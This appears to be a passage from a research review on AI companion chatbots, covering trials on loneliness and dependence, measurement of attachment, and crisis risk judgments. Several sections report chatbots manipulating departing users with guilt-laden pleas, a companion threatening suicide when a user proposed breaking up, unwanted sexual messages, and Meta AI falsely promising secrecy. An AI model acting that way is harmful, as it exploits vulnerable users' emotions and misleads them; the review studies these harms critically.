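*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* used a tougher comparison, keeping a journal, and found that regular friendly chats made no significant difference to loneliness, mood, stress, life satisfaction or feelings of dependency on chatbots. Of the wellbeing measures, only self-esteem differed. Part of a chatbot's benefit could come from putting troubles into words, which journaling also allows but sitting alone for 15 minutes may not. But the comparison included only about 50 people, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the ones De Freitas and colleagues found.

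### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

In the largest randomized trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Most had never used a companion app. Before the trial, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

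The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of conversation (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic. Some participants could talk about anything, some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and some received a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The combinations made nine groups.

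Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less with other people. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare ways of using it but can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The paper mentions holidays and the season as possible causes.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used voice were a little less lonely and less dependent at the end of the month than those who typed, although these advantages faded with longer daily use. The New York Times reported simply that voice made no difference. People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier at the end than people who chose their own topics, but also less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. This does not fit neatly with the view that confiding in a chatbot breeds dependence. The reason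 may be that a set gratitude exercise is very different from turning to a chatbot when distressed.

Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison, because the assigned form affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. If longer conversations do harm, the adjustment leaves out any harm the engaging voice does by keeping people talking.

The trial's most worrying finding is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on both emotional dependence and problematic use. This held after Fang and colleagues accounted for each person's starting scores. The researchers did not assign usage time, which averaged 5.3 minutes a day and ranged from about one minute to 28 between participants.

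Heavy use may have made these people worse off, since time with a chatbot can replace time with friends. But people chose how long to talk, and whatever led them to talk longer could also have made them lonelier. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might spend more evenings with ChatGPT and feel lonelier at the end of the month, even if ChatGPT helped a little. Their starting score would not reflect the breakup, because they were fine when the study began. Some people may also have traits that lead both to long conversations and to growing loneliness.

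Researchers could test whether heavier use harms wellbeing by randomly assigning some people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for 30. Until someone runs such a trial, heavy use is better treated as a warning sign of poor wellbeing than as a known cause of it. A company or clinician looking for struggling users could still reasonably start with the people who use the chatbot most.

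At the start and end of the same trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among those given personal prompts, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those given impersonal prompts.

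A month of personal conversations with ChatGPT seems to make people more inclined to have such conversations with an AI in future. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is much better causal evidence than the link with heavy use. Shi and colleagues call the effect path dependence: a good early experience steers later choices. They worry that people will gradually put less effort into their relationships with each other. But they measured a stated preference, and someone who has learned that ChatGPT is good for talking through a work problem might see their friends just as often.

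### Evidence over longer periods

Following people over time can show which problem tends to come first, although something else may still cause both. In China, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 adolescents in the spring and autumn of 2022, when their average age was about 13. The team used a cross-lagged model, which asks two questions at once:

1. Among students who were equally dependent on AI in spring, were the more depressed ones more dependent by autumn?
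2. Among students who were equally depressed in spring, were the more dependent ones more depressed by autumn?

Depression predicted students' later dependence on AI (standardized coefficient 0.104), but dependence did not significantly predict later depression (0.018). Anxiety showed the same pattern, with coefficients of 0.078 and 0.018. Distressed students were more likely to use AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and students with those motives tended to become more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not predict later dependence.

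Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about dependence on AI is unnecessary for now. That was reasonable for 2022, but their data are weak evidence about current chatbots. The survey counted Siri, smart speakers and social robots as AI, and ChatGPT appeared only at the very end of the year. Oddly, according to the paper, the definition of AI that students read mentioned ChatGPT, which did not exist at the time of the spring survey. Two surveys about half a year apart could also miss a harm that comes and goes within weeks or takes years to develop.

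Studies of more recent use suggest that chatbot use and loneliness affect each other. Diel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which greater chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Moen's summary is a second-hand account on the website of an app maker with an interest in the subject, though the result is unfavourable to chatbots. If the account is right, use and loneliness could reinforce each other, which Huang and colleagues did not find among adolescents using older technology.

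In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied longer use of Replika through Reddit posts. They identified users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything those users had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with three other groups: people from forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, from forums about voice assistants, and from general forums about films and cute animals.

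Replika users probably differed from the comparison groups to begin with, so the team matched people on their posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group. The team then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend that affects both equally.

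Yuan and colleagues used programs trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch to count posts that sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. All three kinds of post increased among Replika users relative to every other group. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers count among the more positive changes.

The paper's headline estimates of the effect on lonely language range from 63% to 106%, depending on the comparison group. Most of this effect comes from declines in the other groups. In the paper's table, lonely language fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in those groups and hardly changed among Replika users (up 0.03). The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Replika users would otherwise have improved too. Suicidal language is a clearer concern because it rose among Replika users (by 0.12) and fell in the other groups (by 0.10 to 0.19).

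The study's timing is also a problem. Someone may first post in a Replika forum months after installing the app, so the "before" year can include a good deal of use. People may also join such a forum because something has gone wrong in their lives or with the app. The team began its search in January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic role-play and large numbers of distressed users posted in the forums. Matching people whose pasts look similar doesn't account for why one of them started posting about Replika that week.

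The same team interviewed 18 companion app users, who described both benefits and drawbacks. Early on, people valued being able to say anything without being judged. One man whose partner had died gave a Character.AI character a personality like hers and told it everything. As relationships deepened, some users also described discomfort, relying on the chatbot too much, or withdrawing from other people. This suggests that the same person could benefit at first and be worse off later, which a study with a single measurement would miss.

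### Who does well and who does badly

An average effect near zero can result from large gains for some people and large losses for others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Frequency of use was not significantly linked to loneliness. Longer sessions were weakly linked to it (a correlation of 0.10), but that link was no longer significant once the analysis included personality and social life. A tendency toward negative emotions and a small social network predicted loneliness far better than time spent with a chatbot did.

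The team then used a computer method that groups similar respondents and settled on seven profiles:

| Profile | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Average to low | Low |
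| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | Average, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Low | Average |

The "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users both scored high on problematic use. The first group had adequate social lives and said the chatbot had helped their relationships with people, while the second was lonely, socialized little and preferred chatbots to humans. Judged by problematic-use scores alone, the two groups would have seemed equally at risk.

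The seven profiles overlap. A standard measure of how well each respondent fits their profile averaged slightly below zero, which means many respondents were about as close to another profile as to their own. The choice of seven profiles was partly a judgment call. The survey was also conducted only once, so it can't show whether the fulfilled users stay fulfilled.

SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog post, describes an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. Yutong Zhang, who led the research, compared AI companionship to a snack or junk food. Confiding in a chatbot may lower wellbeing, as the post says, but people in trouble also have more to confide, and those without friends have fewer people to confide in.

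### How researchers measure dependence

In the survey of Chinese adolescents, Huang and colleagues measured dependence on AI with five statements about core symptoms from a smartphone addiction scale. They replaced the smartphone with AI, so that one statement read "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". Students answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and an average above 2 counted as dependence. By this standard, 17.1% were dependent in spring and 24.2% in autumn.

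That threshold is low. If 2 meant "disagree" and 3 meant "agree", a student who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. Other scales, such as the eight-item one in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, avoid this problem because they have no clinical cutoff. They can rank people from less to more dependent but can't show how many of them have a problem.

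Borrowed scales can overcount emotional dependence in other ways too. For example, a student who needs ChatGPT only for homework could still agree with the statement about feeling anxious and upset.

Questions about withdrawal have a similar weakness. Addiction research treats distress at being unable to get a drug as a symptom, but missing someone is a normal part of a relationship. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. This could mean that good chatbot relationships are addictive, or just that people miss what they value. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* also compares users' grief over the loss of erotic role-play to withdrawal, but accepts that it may not be a diagnosable condition.

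These scales can also underestimate emotional dependence on Replika. One of its more distinctive signs is guilt about neglecting the chatbot, but there is no reason for a smartphone questionnaire to include a question about guilt over neglecting the phone.

Newer scales are designed to measure the bond separately. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that its developers tested with 1,259 people. The scale distinguishes feeling close to an AI, using it in place of human contact, and believing that it deserves moral consideration. The editorial proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a bond can support a person's life and becomes a concern when they repeatedly struggle to adapt to changes in it. This seems more sensible than treating every strong bond as a symptom.

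Researchers still disagree about whether people can be addicted to chatbots. In January 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues argued in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that people become addicted to role-play, companionship or endless questions and answers. The "genie" in the title refers to getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that they studied 334 Reddit posts and comments. Users described failed attempts to quit and chatbots that dominated their thoughts, both of which match established criteria for behavioral addiction.

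*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more skeptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that they did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. People can still form meaningful bonds with these systems, and their involvement varies widely.

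The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Someone who writes that they can't stop using Character.AI may be accurately describing a serious problem, but a collection of such posts doesn't establish a new disorder. That would require clinical assessments showing that the use impairs people's lives, that the impairment lasts, and that depression or loneliness doesn't explain it better. The review's conclusion about attachment is the more surprising of the two, given how many researchers take attachment for granted, but it fits the limited interview evidence on separation distress. Insufficient evidence of addiction doesn't rule it out, and people who are losing sleep or friends over a chatbot need help whatever their problem is called.

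### OpenAI's estimate

Companies can see what users write, so they can estimate how common attachment is without a questionnaire. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that these signs appear in 0.03% of messages. OpenAI is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is fairly close to how researchers define emotional dependence.

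On the same page, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure matches the attachment figure only by coincidence. One person can show signs of more than one problem, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

An estimate of 0.15% means 1,500 of every million weekly users, which adds up to many people for a product as popular as ChatGPT. The rate is still far below the 24% of Chinese adolescents who counted as dependent on AI, or the 76% of companion app users with light to moderate dependence in the survey that Diel and colleagues cite. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. A questionnaire can pick up mild agreement with a few statements, while OpenAI looked for signs of trouble in what people happened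 to type during one week. The populations also differ, because most people open ChatGPT for help with a task, while many open a companion app for company.

OpenAI warns that its figures could change materially as its methods improve. When a problem is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people without it than with it. If 1,500 people in a million have the problem, a detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else will produce about 2,000 false alarms. The detector is also likely to miss some people who have the problem, because some users will not mention it. Outside researchers can't easily check for either kind of error without access to the conversations.

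## Manipulation of attached users

Manipulation works on people's emotions or weaknesses, while persuasion gives them reasons they can weigh and reject. Suppose a user tells a companion app that they want to cancel their subscription. The app could try to persuade them by listing the features they would lose. If it pleads "don't abandon me" instead, that is manipulation, because the plea relies on guilt and gives no reason to think the subscription is worth the money.

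An emotional message isn't necessarily manipulative. A friend who says "I'll miss you" at the end of a visit also stirs an emotion, but doesn't profit from a longer visit and still lets the visitor leave.

Language models can produce needy speech that nobody planned. Their training text includes plenty of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay, so a model playing a devoted partner may respond to a goodbye by begging the user to stay. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that manipulative output can persist even when a company tries to prevent it. It adds that developers can tune a model to keep conversations going.

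Outside researchers usually can't tell whether a company intended its chatbot's behavior, so many judge the chatbot by its effects. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) looks for "dark patterns", which it defines as designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. This definition is sensible for protecting users, because the harm to them is the same either way. But to accuse a company of manipulating its users, we need evidence that people there chose the behavior, or knew about it and let it continue.

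### How attachment can make money

The worry about attached users goes roughly like this:

1. The user confides in the chatbot. Over time, the chat history comes to include what they are afraid of, who has hurt them and what comforts them.
2. The software gives the model parts of this history, so later replies can draw on it.
3. The company earns more if the user spends longer in an app that shows ads, or keeps paying for a subscription or extras.
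4. An appeal such as "I was so lonely without you" can achieve both, especially with someone who already feels guilty about neglecting the chatbot, as some Replika users did.

Researchers have documented the commercial side of this manipulation well. According to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), the companion apps Replika and Kindroid charge for better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. Rauh and colleagues tested five popular companion apps in November 2025 and found sales pitches built around the user's relationship with the companion. Replika placed the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens. Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the tester tried to look at them. Three of the apps gave the relationship a level, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy".

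The team counted 276 dark patterns in the five apps. The count includes both serious cases and routine marketing, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a small X, so it is better evidence that the apps sell aggressively than that they harm users.

The incentive also depends on how a company makes its money. Advertising income grows with time in the app, but a flat subscription brings in the same amount however long someone chats, and long chats cost more to run. A company funded by subscriptions mainly needs users not to cancel. It may still want them to chat often, since people who use an app every day are probably less likely to cancel.

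### What people argued in 2023

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, published *The Luring Test*, a blog post by its attorney Michael Atleson. Atleson argued that chatbots have an advantage over older forms of advertising because people trust them more than they should. People tend to assume that a machine is impartial, and a chatbot that uses "I" and emojis can seem to be on their side. A company could use this trust to steer people into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or work.

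Atleson warned that such steering could break the law whether or not the company intended it. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Atleson also wrote in the post that chatbots should clearly separate paid content from ordinary answers, and that people should know whether they are talking to a machine.

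The post refers to chatbots built for companionship, but it has little about attachment and nothing about goodbyes. Its argument is an analogy with earlier cases over tricks in online sales, and it contains no data on chatbots. Some of the academic commentary was similar. For example, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's worry that companies would use what users confided for targeted marketing was a prediction.

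In 2022, Laestadius and colleagues analyzed Replika users' Reddit posts and found that a chatbot's apparent needs could make people feel guilty. But the posts couldn't show how often apps sent messages expressing such needs or whether the messages kept people talking.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Two years later, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested both questions in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They studied the moment when users say goodbye because it clearly signals that they want to stop. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that a company whose app earns money from engagement is tempted to use this moment to delay the user's departure.

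In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell from the user, such as "gtg" or "talk to you later". Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some groups of the longest, more than half included one.

The team then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and read each reply. (The abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells", but no real users took part.) The share of replies that they judged manipulative varied widely:

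| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%.

The team tested whether such replies work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

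| Reply to the goodbye | Frequency in the audit (per 1,000) | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 58 | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 50 | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 74 | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
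| "You're leaving already?" | 128 | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

(The messages are shortened, and each stands for a type of tactic. In another 12 audited replies, the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies fit more than one type.)

All five messages kept people in the chat longer than the friendly farewell did. The widely quoted "14-fold" increase refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" message. The increase is so large because hardly anyone writes again after a friendly farewell. The extra time was about 80 seconds, which is minor on one evening but could add up for someone who chats every day.

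Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the other messages made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many also stayed polite. After the chatbot, Jessie, "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after eight that evening.

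In another experiment, "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so the tactic doesn't require an attached user. It also did not make people want to quit the app. This is probably the study's most worrying result, because a company that kept whatever worked would end up with the message that users object to least. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. Participants did, however, rate the message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A later summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they suspect manipulation, so learning about the tactic may offer some protection.

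The experiments have two important weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have particularly wanted to leave. Also, "I want to say one more thing" leaves the conversation unfinished as well as appealing to emotion. The researchers did not test an innocent question, such as "What are you having for dinner?", which might also have kept people talking for a minute.

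The experiments also provide little evidence about attached users, who are the main concern here, because participants had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes. Guilt did not explain why any of them stayed. "I need you" had the smallest effect on these participants, but it could have a much larger effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to do ethically.

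### Is it a design choice?

Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. There was also a gap between PolyBuzz and Chai. If language models generally begged users to stay, we would expect the apps to behave more alike. The companies' choices of model, instructions and characters therefore probably matter a great deal.

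This is weaker evidence that the other five companies wanted the behavior. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it differs from the others in several ways. Money alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed ads, yet Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's or Talkie's. On platforms where users write the characters, some characters may also grab the user's arm because an amateur author wanted to write a possessive boyfriend.

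The audit didn't cover general-purpose chatbots, which most people who want support seem to use. Joshi and colleagues cite an example of ChatGPT ending an answer with the teaser "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which is similar to "one more thing". They also criticize the reminder ChatGPT shows during long sessions. Its "keep chatting" button is large and black, while the option to end the session is small text reading "This was helpful".

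Some of their other examples seem too ordinary to count as dark patterns. When a user asked for help choosing furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues count this as pushing the user to reveal more than they intended, but a good interior designer would ask the same thing. They also misreport the farewell audit when they write that 21% of responses implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. The figure is 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of the replies from the five apps.

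### Pressure and harassment in longer relationships

The best evidence on attached users comes from interviews. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could often read what the companion had written instead of relying on participants' memories.

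The companion chatbots coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed to advance the relationship. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges or baited users into arguments. When one participant suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide. Someone who has come to feel responsible for the companion could find this threat harder to dismiss than a stranger would.

Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some people because they had already posted about their experiences, so the sample probably overrepresents dramatic stories. The study shows that some young users have these experiences, but not how common they are.

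App store reviews offer a much larger sample. One analysis of 35,105 negative reviews of Replika identified 800, about 2.3%, that were relevant to sexual harassment, meaning that the chatbot made sexual remarks or advances that the user did not want. The share of all users whom Replika harassed could be much higher or lower, partly because reviews, like the Reddit posts, come only from people who chose to write. The analysis also left out satisfied users by starting from negative reviews. Reviewers may complain about sexual messages without saying whether they had asked for romance, and since Replika has changed repeatedly, complaints about one version may not apply to the next.

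Even so, 800 reviews are too many to dismiss as a few people's bad luck. Unwanted sexual messages are harmful whether or not they make users stay, and they are also manipulative if the company uses them to sell something. According to a complaint that Joshi and colleagues cite, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user tried and failed to open one, the chatbot suggested that they might someday upgrade to the paid version together.

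The problem now seems to vary a lot by app. In the November 2025 tests, Rauh and colleagues recorded 32 cases of erotic or objectifying content. Linky produced 24 of them, including messages offering nude pictures, and Replika produced none. The tests were short, so they could easily have missed messages that appear only after weeks of use.

### What companies do with users' confidences

People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families or therapists, and chatbots can mislead them about what happens to that information. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they had a secret and asked it to promise not to tell, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Yet employees at chatbot companies may routinely read chat logs for safety, research and product development.

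Meta trains its models on users' chats with Meta AI and does not let them opt out. In October 2025, it also announced that it would use these chats to personalize the content and ads people see. OpenAI has announced ads in the free version of ChatGPT.

It is harder to tell how companion apps use personal data. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief by the team that tested the five apps, reports that all five acknowledge tracking users and using data for advertising, but their policies leave it unclear whether this includes what people write to their companions. Linky and Nomi reserve the right to use personal data for "any purpose". Replika describes training its AI as necessary for providing the service, which implies that users have no say in it. These policies describe what the companies allow themselves to do, so they don't prove that any app has sold users' messages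 to an advertiser.

Private conversations can also leak without anyone trying to profit from them. Some Meta AI users pressed a "share" button without realizing that it would let anyone find their chats. In *Replika*, an undated privacy review by the Mozilla Foundation, testers opened an account with the password "11111111".

People most fear that a company will notice when a user is at a low point and sell to them at that moment. For example, someone who has just written about being dumped might see an offer for a more affectionate companion. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies do this. That is only mildly reassuring, because the offer would look ordinary to the user, which would make the practice hard to detect from outside.

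They also write that nobody has yet seen a chatbot company make users pay to avoid losing something they already have. This seems too generous, because Luka moved existing Replika features into a paid subscription that some users couldn't afford. Luka may just have needed the income, but those users had to pay or lose part of the relationship.

### Warmth without pressure

A chatbot's expressions of affection can help people, as the caring companion did in the loneliness experiments. Nguyen and colleagues argue that affection for an AI can be meaningful without harming the user's wellbeing or independence. A rule against all emotional language would therefore deprive lonely people of something valuable. Some users also choose jealous or possessive characters because they enjoy the drama, as they might in a film about a terrible relationship.

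A chatbot can be warm without making it harder for users to leave. In the goodbye experiment, the friendly farewell was "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", and hardly anyone stayed because of it. Joshi and colleagues suggest letting users opt in to simulated emotion instead of making it the default, although a lonely user might opt in to the messages that later make it hard to stop chatting.

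### What would show intent

The AI Accountability Lab argues that including design elements already known to be manipulative is sufficient evidence of a company's intent. That is reasonable for relationship levels, prices and subscription screens, which somebody had to design and approve, but much less convincing for sentences that a model generates. The team recorded 171 human-like touches in the five apps. Of these, 67 were in the interface and 84 in the model's output, and the team couldn't tell for the other 20. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also distinguish human-like cues that designers put in from human qualities that users read into a system. A company clearly chooses the cues, but only partly controls which qualities users read into the system.

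On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement about companies that manipulate their AI systems' behavior against consumers' reasonable expectations, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that the proposal separates intentional steering from errors caused by the limits of the technology, which generally concern the agency less. Atleson's post covered steering that was unfair "deliberately or not", so intent may matter more now than it did in 2023.

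For a companion app that begs users to stay, good evidence of intent would include:

- hidden instructions that tell the model to discourage users from leaving
- training that rewards the model for longer sessions or renewed subscriptions
- records of a test in which staff compared several replies to goodbyes and kept the one that held people longest
- internal messages showing that staff knew users were staying out of guilt or distress, and did nothing.

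The companies hold nearly all of this information, so it is most likely to come out through lawsuits, regulators or former employees. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the replies they found came from developers' instructions, from training or from neither.

Outsiders could partly identify the source of the begging by giving the underlying model the same character and the same goodbye, without the company's additions. If begging appears in the app's replies but not in the model's own, the company's instructions or training are probably responsible. Researchers would need to know which model an app runs on, and none of the five apps in the 2025 tests discloses that.

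## Misjudged risk and late referral in a crisis

A chatbot can also harm a user when nobody benefits from the harm. Suppose someone writes that they have barely slept for weeks and that their family would be better off without them. A reply such as "Everyone feels low sometimes, and this will pass" is kind, but it treats a possible suicide risk as ordinary low mood. Such inaccurate reassurance is dangerous mainly because it can convince the user or a worried relative that the user doesn't need help yet.

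Responding well to a crisis takes two steps: a chatbot has to judge how serious the danger is, then act on that judgment. Acting can mean asking directly about suicidal thoughts or making a referral, which is advice to contact someone such as a clinician or crisis line. A chatbot can do either step without the other. It might rate a case as grave when a researcher asks for its opinion, yet offer only sympathy to a user in the same situation. It might also give a crisis number whenever the word "depressed" appears, with hardly any judgment of the danger.

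Developers can't solve the problem by having a chatbot treat every distressed user as being in crisis. A grieving person who gets a hotline number in reply to every message may stop talking about the grief or start ignoring the number.

### Judging the danger

The best-known tests of chatbots' judgment from 2023 are by two Israeli psychologists, Elyoseph and Levkovich. In *Beyond human expertise* (2023), they gave the free version of ChatGPT a case that other researchers had written for a study of therapists. The case describes Jane, who is 37 and lives alone. Her father died two years ago, she is about to lose a job she has held for ten years, and the boyfriend she hoped to marry has left her. She sleeps badly, can't concentrate and dreads the future.

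The case has four versions, based on a theory that suicide risk is highest when people feel both that they are a burden to others and that they do not belong. In each version, Jane feels either useful or like a burden, and has either close friends or nobody to turn to. ChatGPT answered six questions about her on a scale from 1 to 7. Its answers to two of them, on how likely she was to attempt suicide and to make a serious attempt, formed a score for the risk of an attempt.

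The first study used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*, repeated it with the May versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both studies compared the scores with those of 379 people trained in mental health professions, who had rated Jane for the original research:

| Jane's situation | Professionals (standard deviation) | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, May | GPT-4, May |
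|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels useful, has friends | 2.3 (1.0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Feels useful, has nobody | 2.9 (1.3) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Feels like a burden, has friends | 3.1 (1.2) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Feels like a burden, has nobody | 4.1 (1.2) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| **Average Z score** | | **−1.21** | **−0.83** | **+0.01** |

For the most dangerous version of the case, the March model of ChatGPT rated the risk at 2.7, while the professionals' average was 4.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. ChatGPT's rating was therefore about 1.17 standard deviations below the average (a Z score of −1.17). If the professionals' ratings follow a bell curve, only about 12% of them would have rated the risk lower than ChatGPT did.

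The published figures for this version are slightly inconsistent. The first paper puts ChatGPT at the 5th percentile, not the 12th, and the 5th percentile would require a rating of about 2.2. The average of −1.21 also requires the lower rating, since 2.7 would make it −1.10. So 2.7 may be a misprint. If so, the March model underrated the most dangerous case by more than the table shows.

Ignoring the signs, GPT-4's estimates differed from the professionals' by only 0.17 on average, so its average of +0.01 was not the result of large errors cancelling out. GPT-4 also raised its estimate when Jane had either problem, as the professionals did, while the March model stayed at 1.5 until she had both.

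The March version of GPT-3.5 rated Jane's mental pain at 6 or more out of 7 in every version of her case, and its ratings for suicidal thoughts were, on average, close to the professionals'. But it underrated the chance that she would act on those thoughts, so a reply based on these ratings could sound perceptive and sympathetic and still be falsely reassuring. On some questions, GPT-4 rated Jane as worse off than the professionals did, which is probably the safer error in a case like hers. It rated her pain one standard deviation above their average and her resilience 0.89 standard deviations below it.

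The studies are small. Each model rated each version of the case three times, and every version was about the same fictional woman. The three ratings were often identical, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was right.

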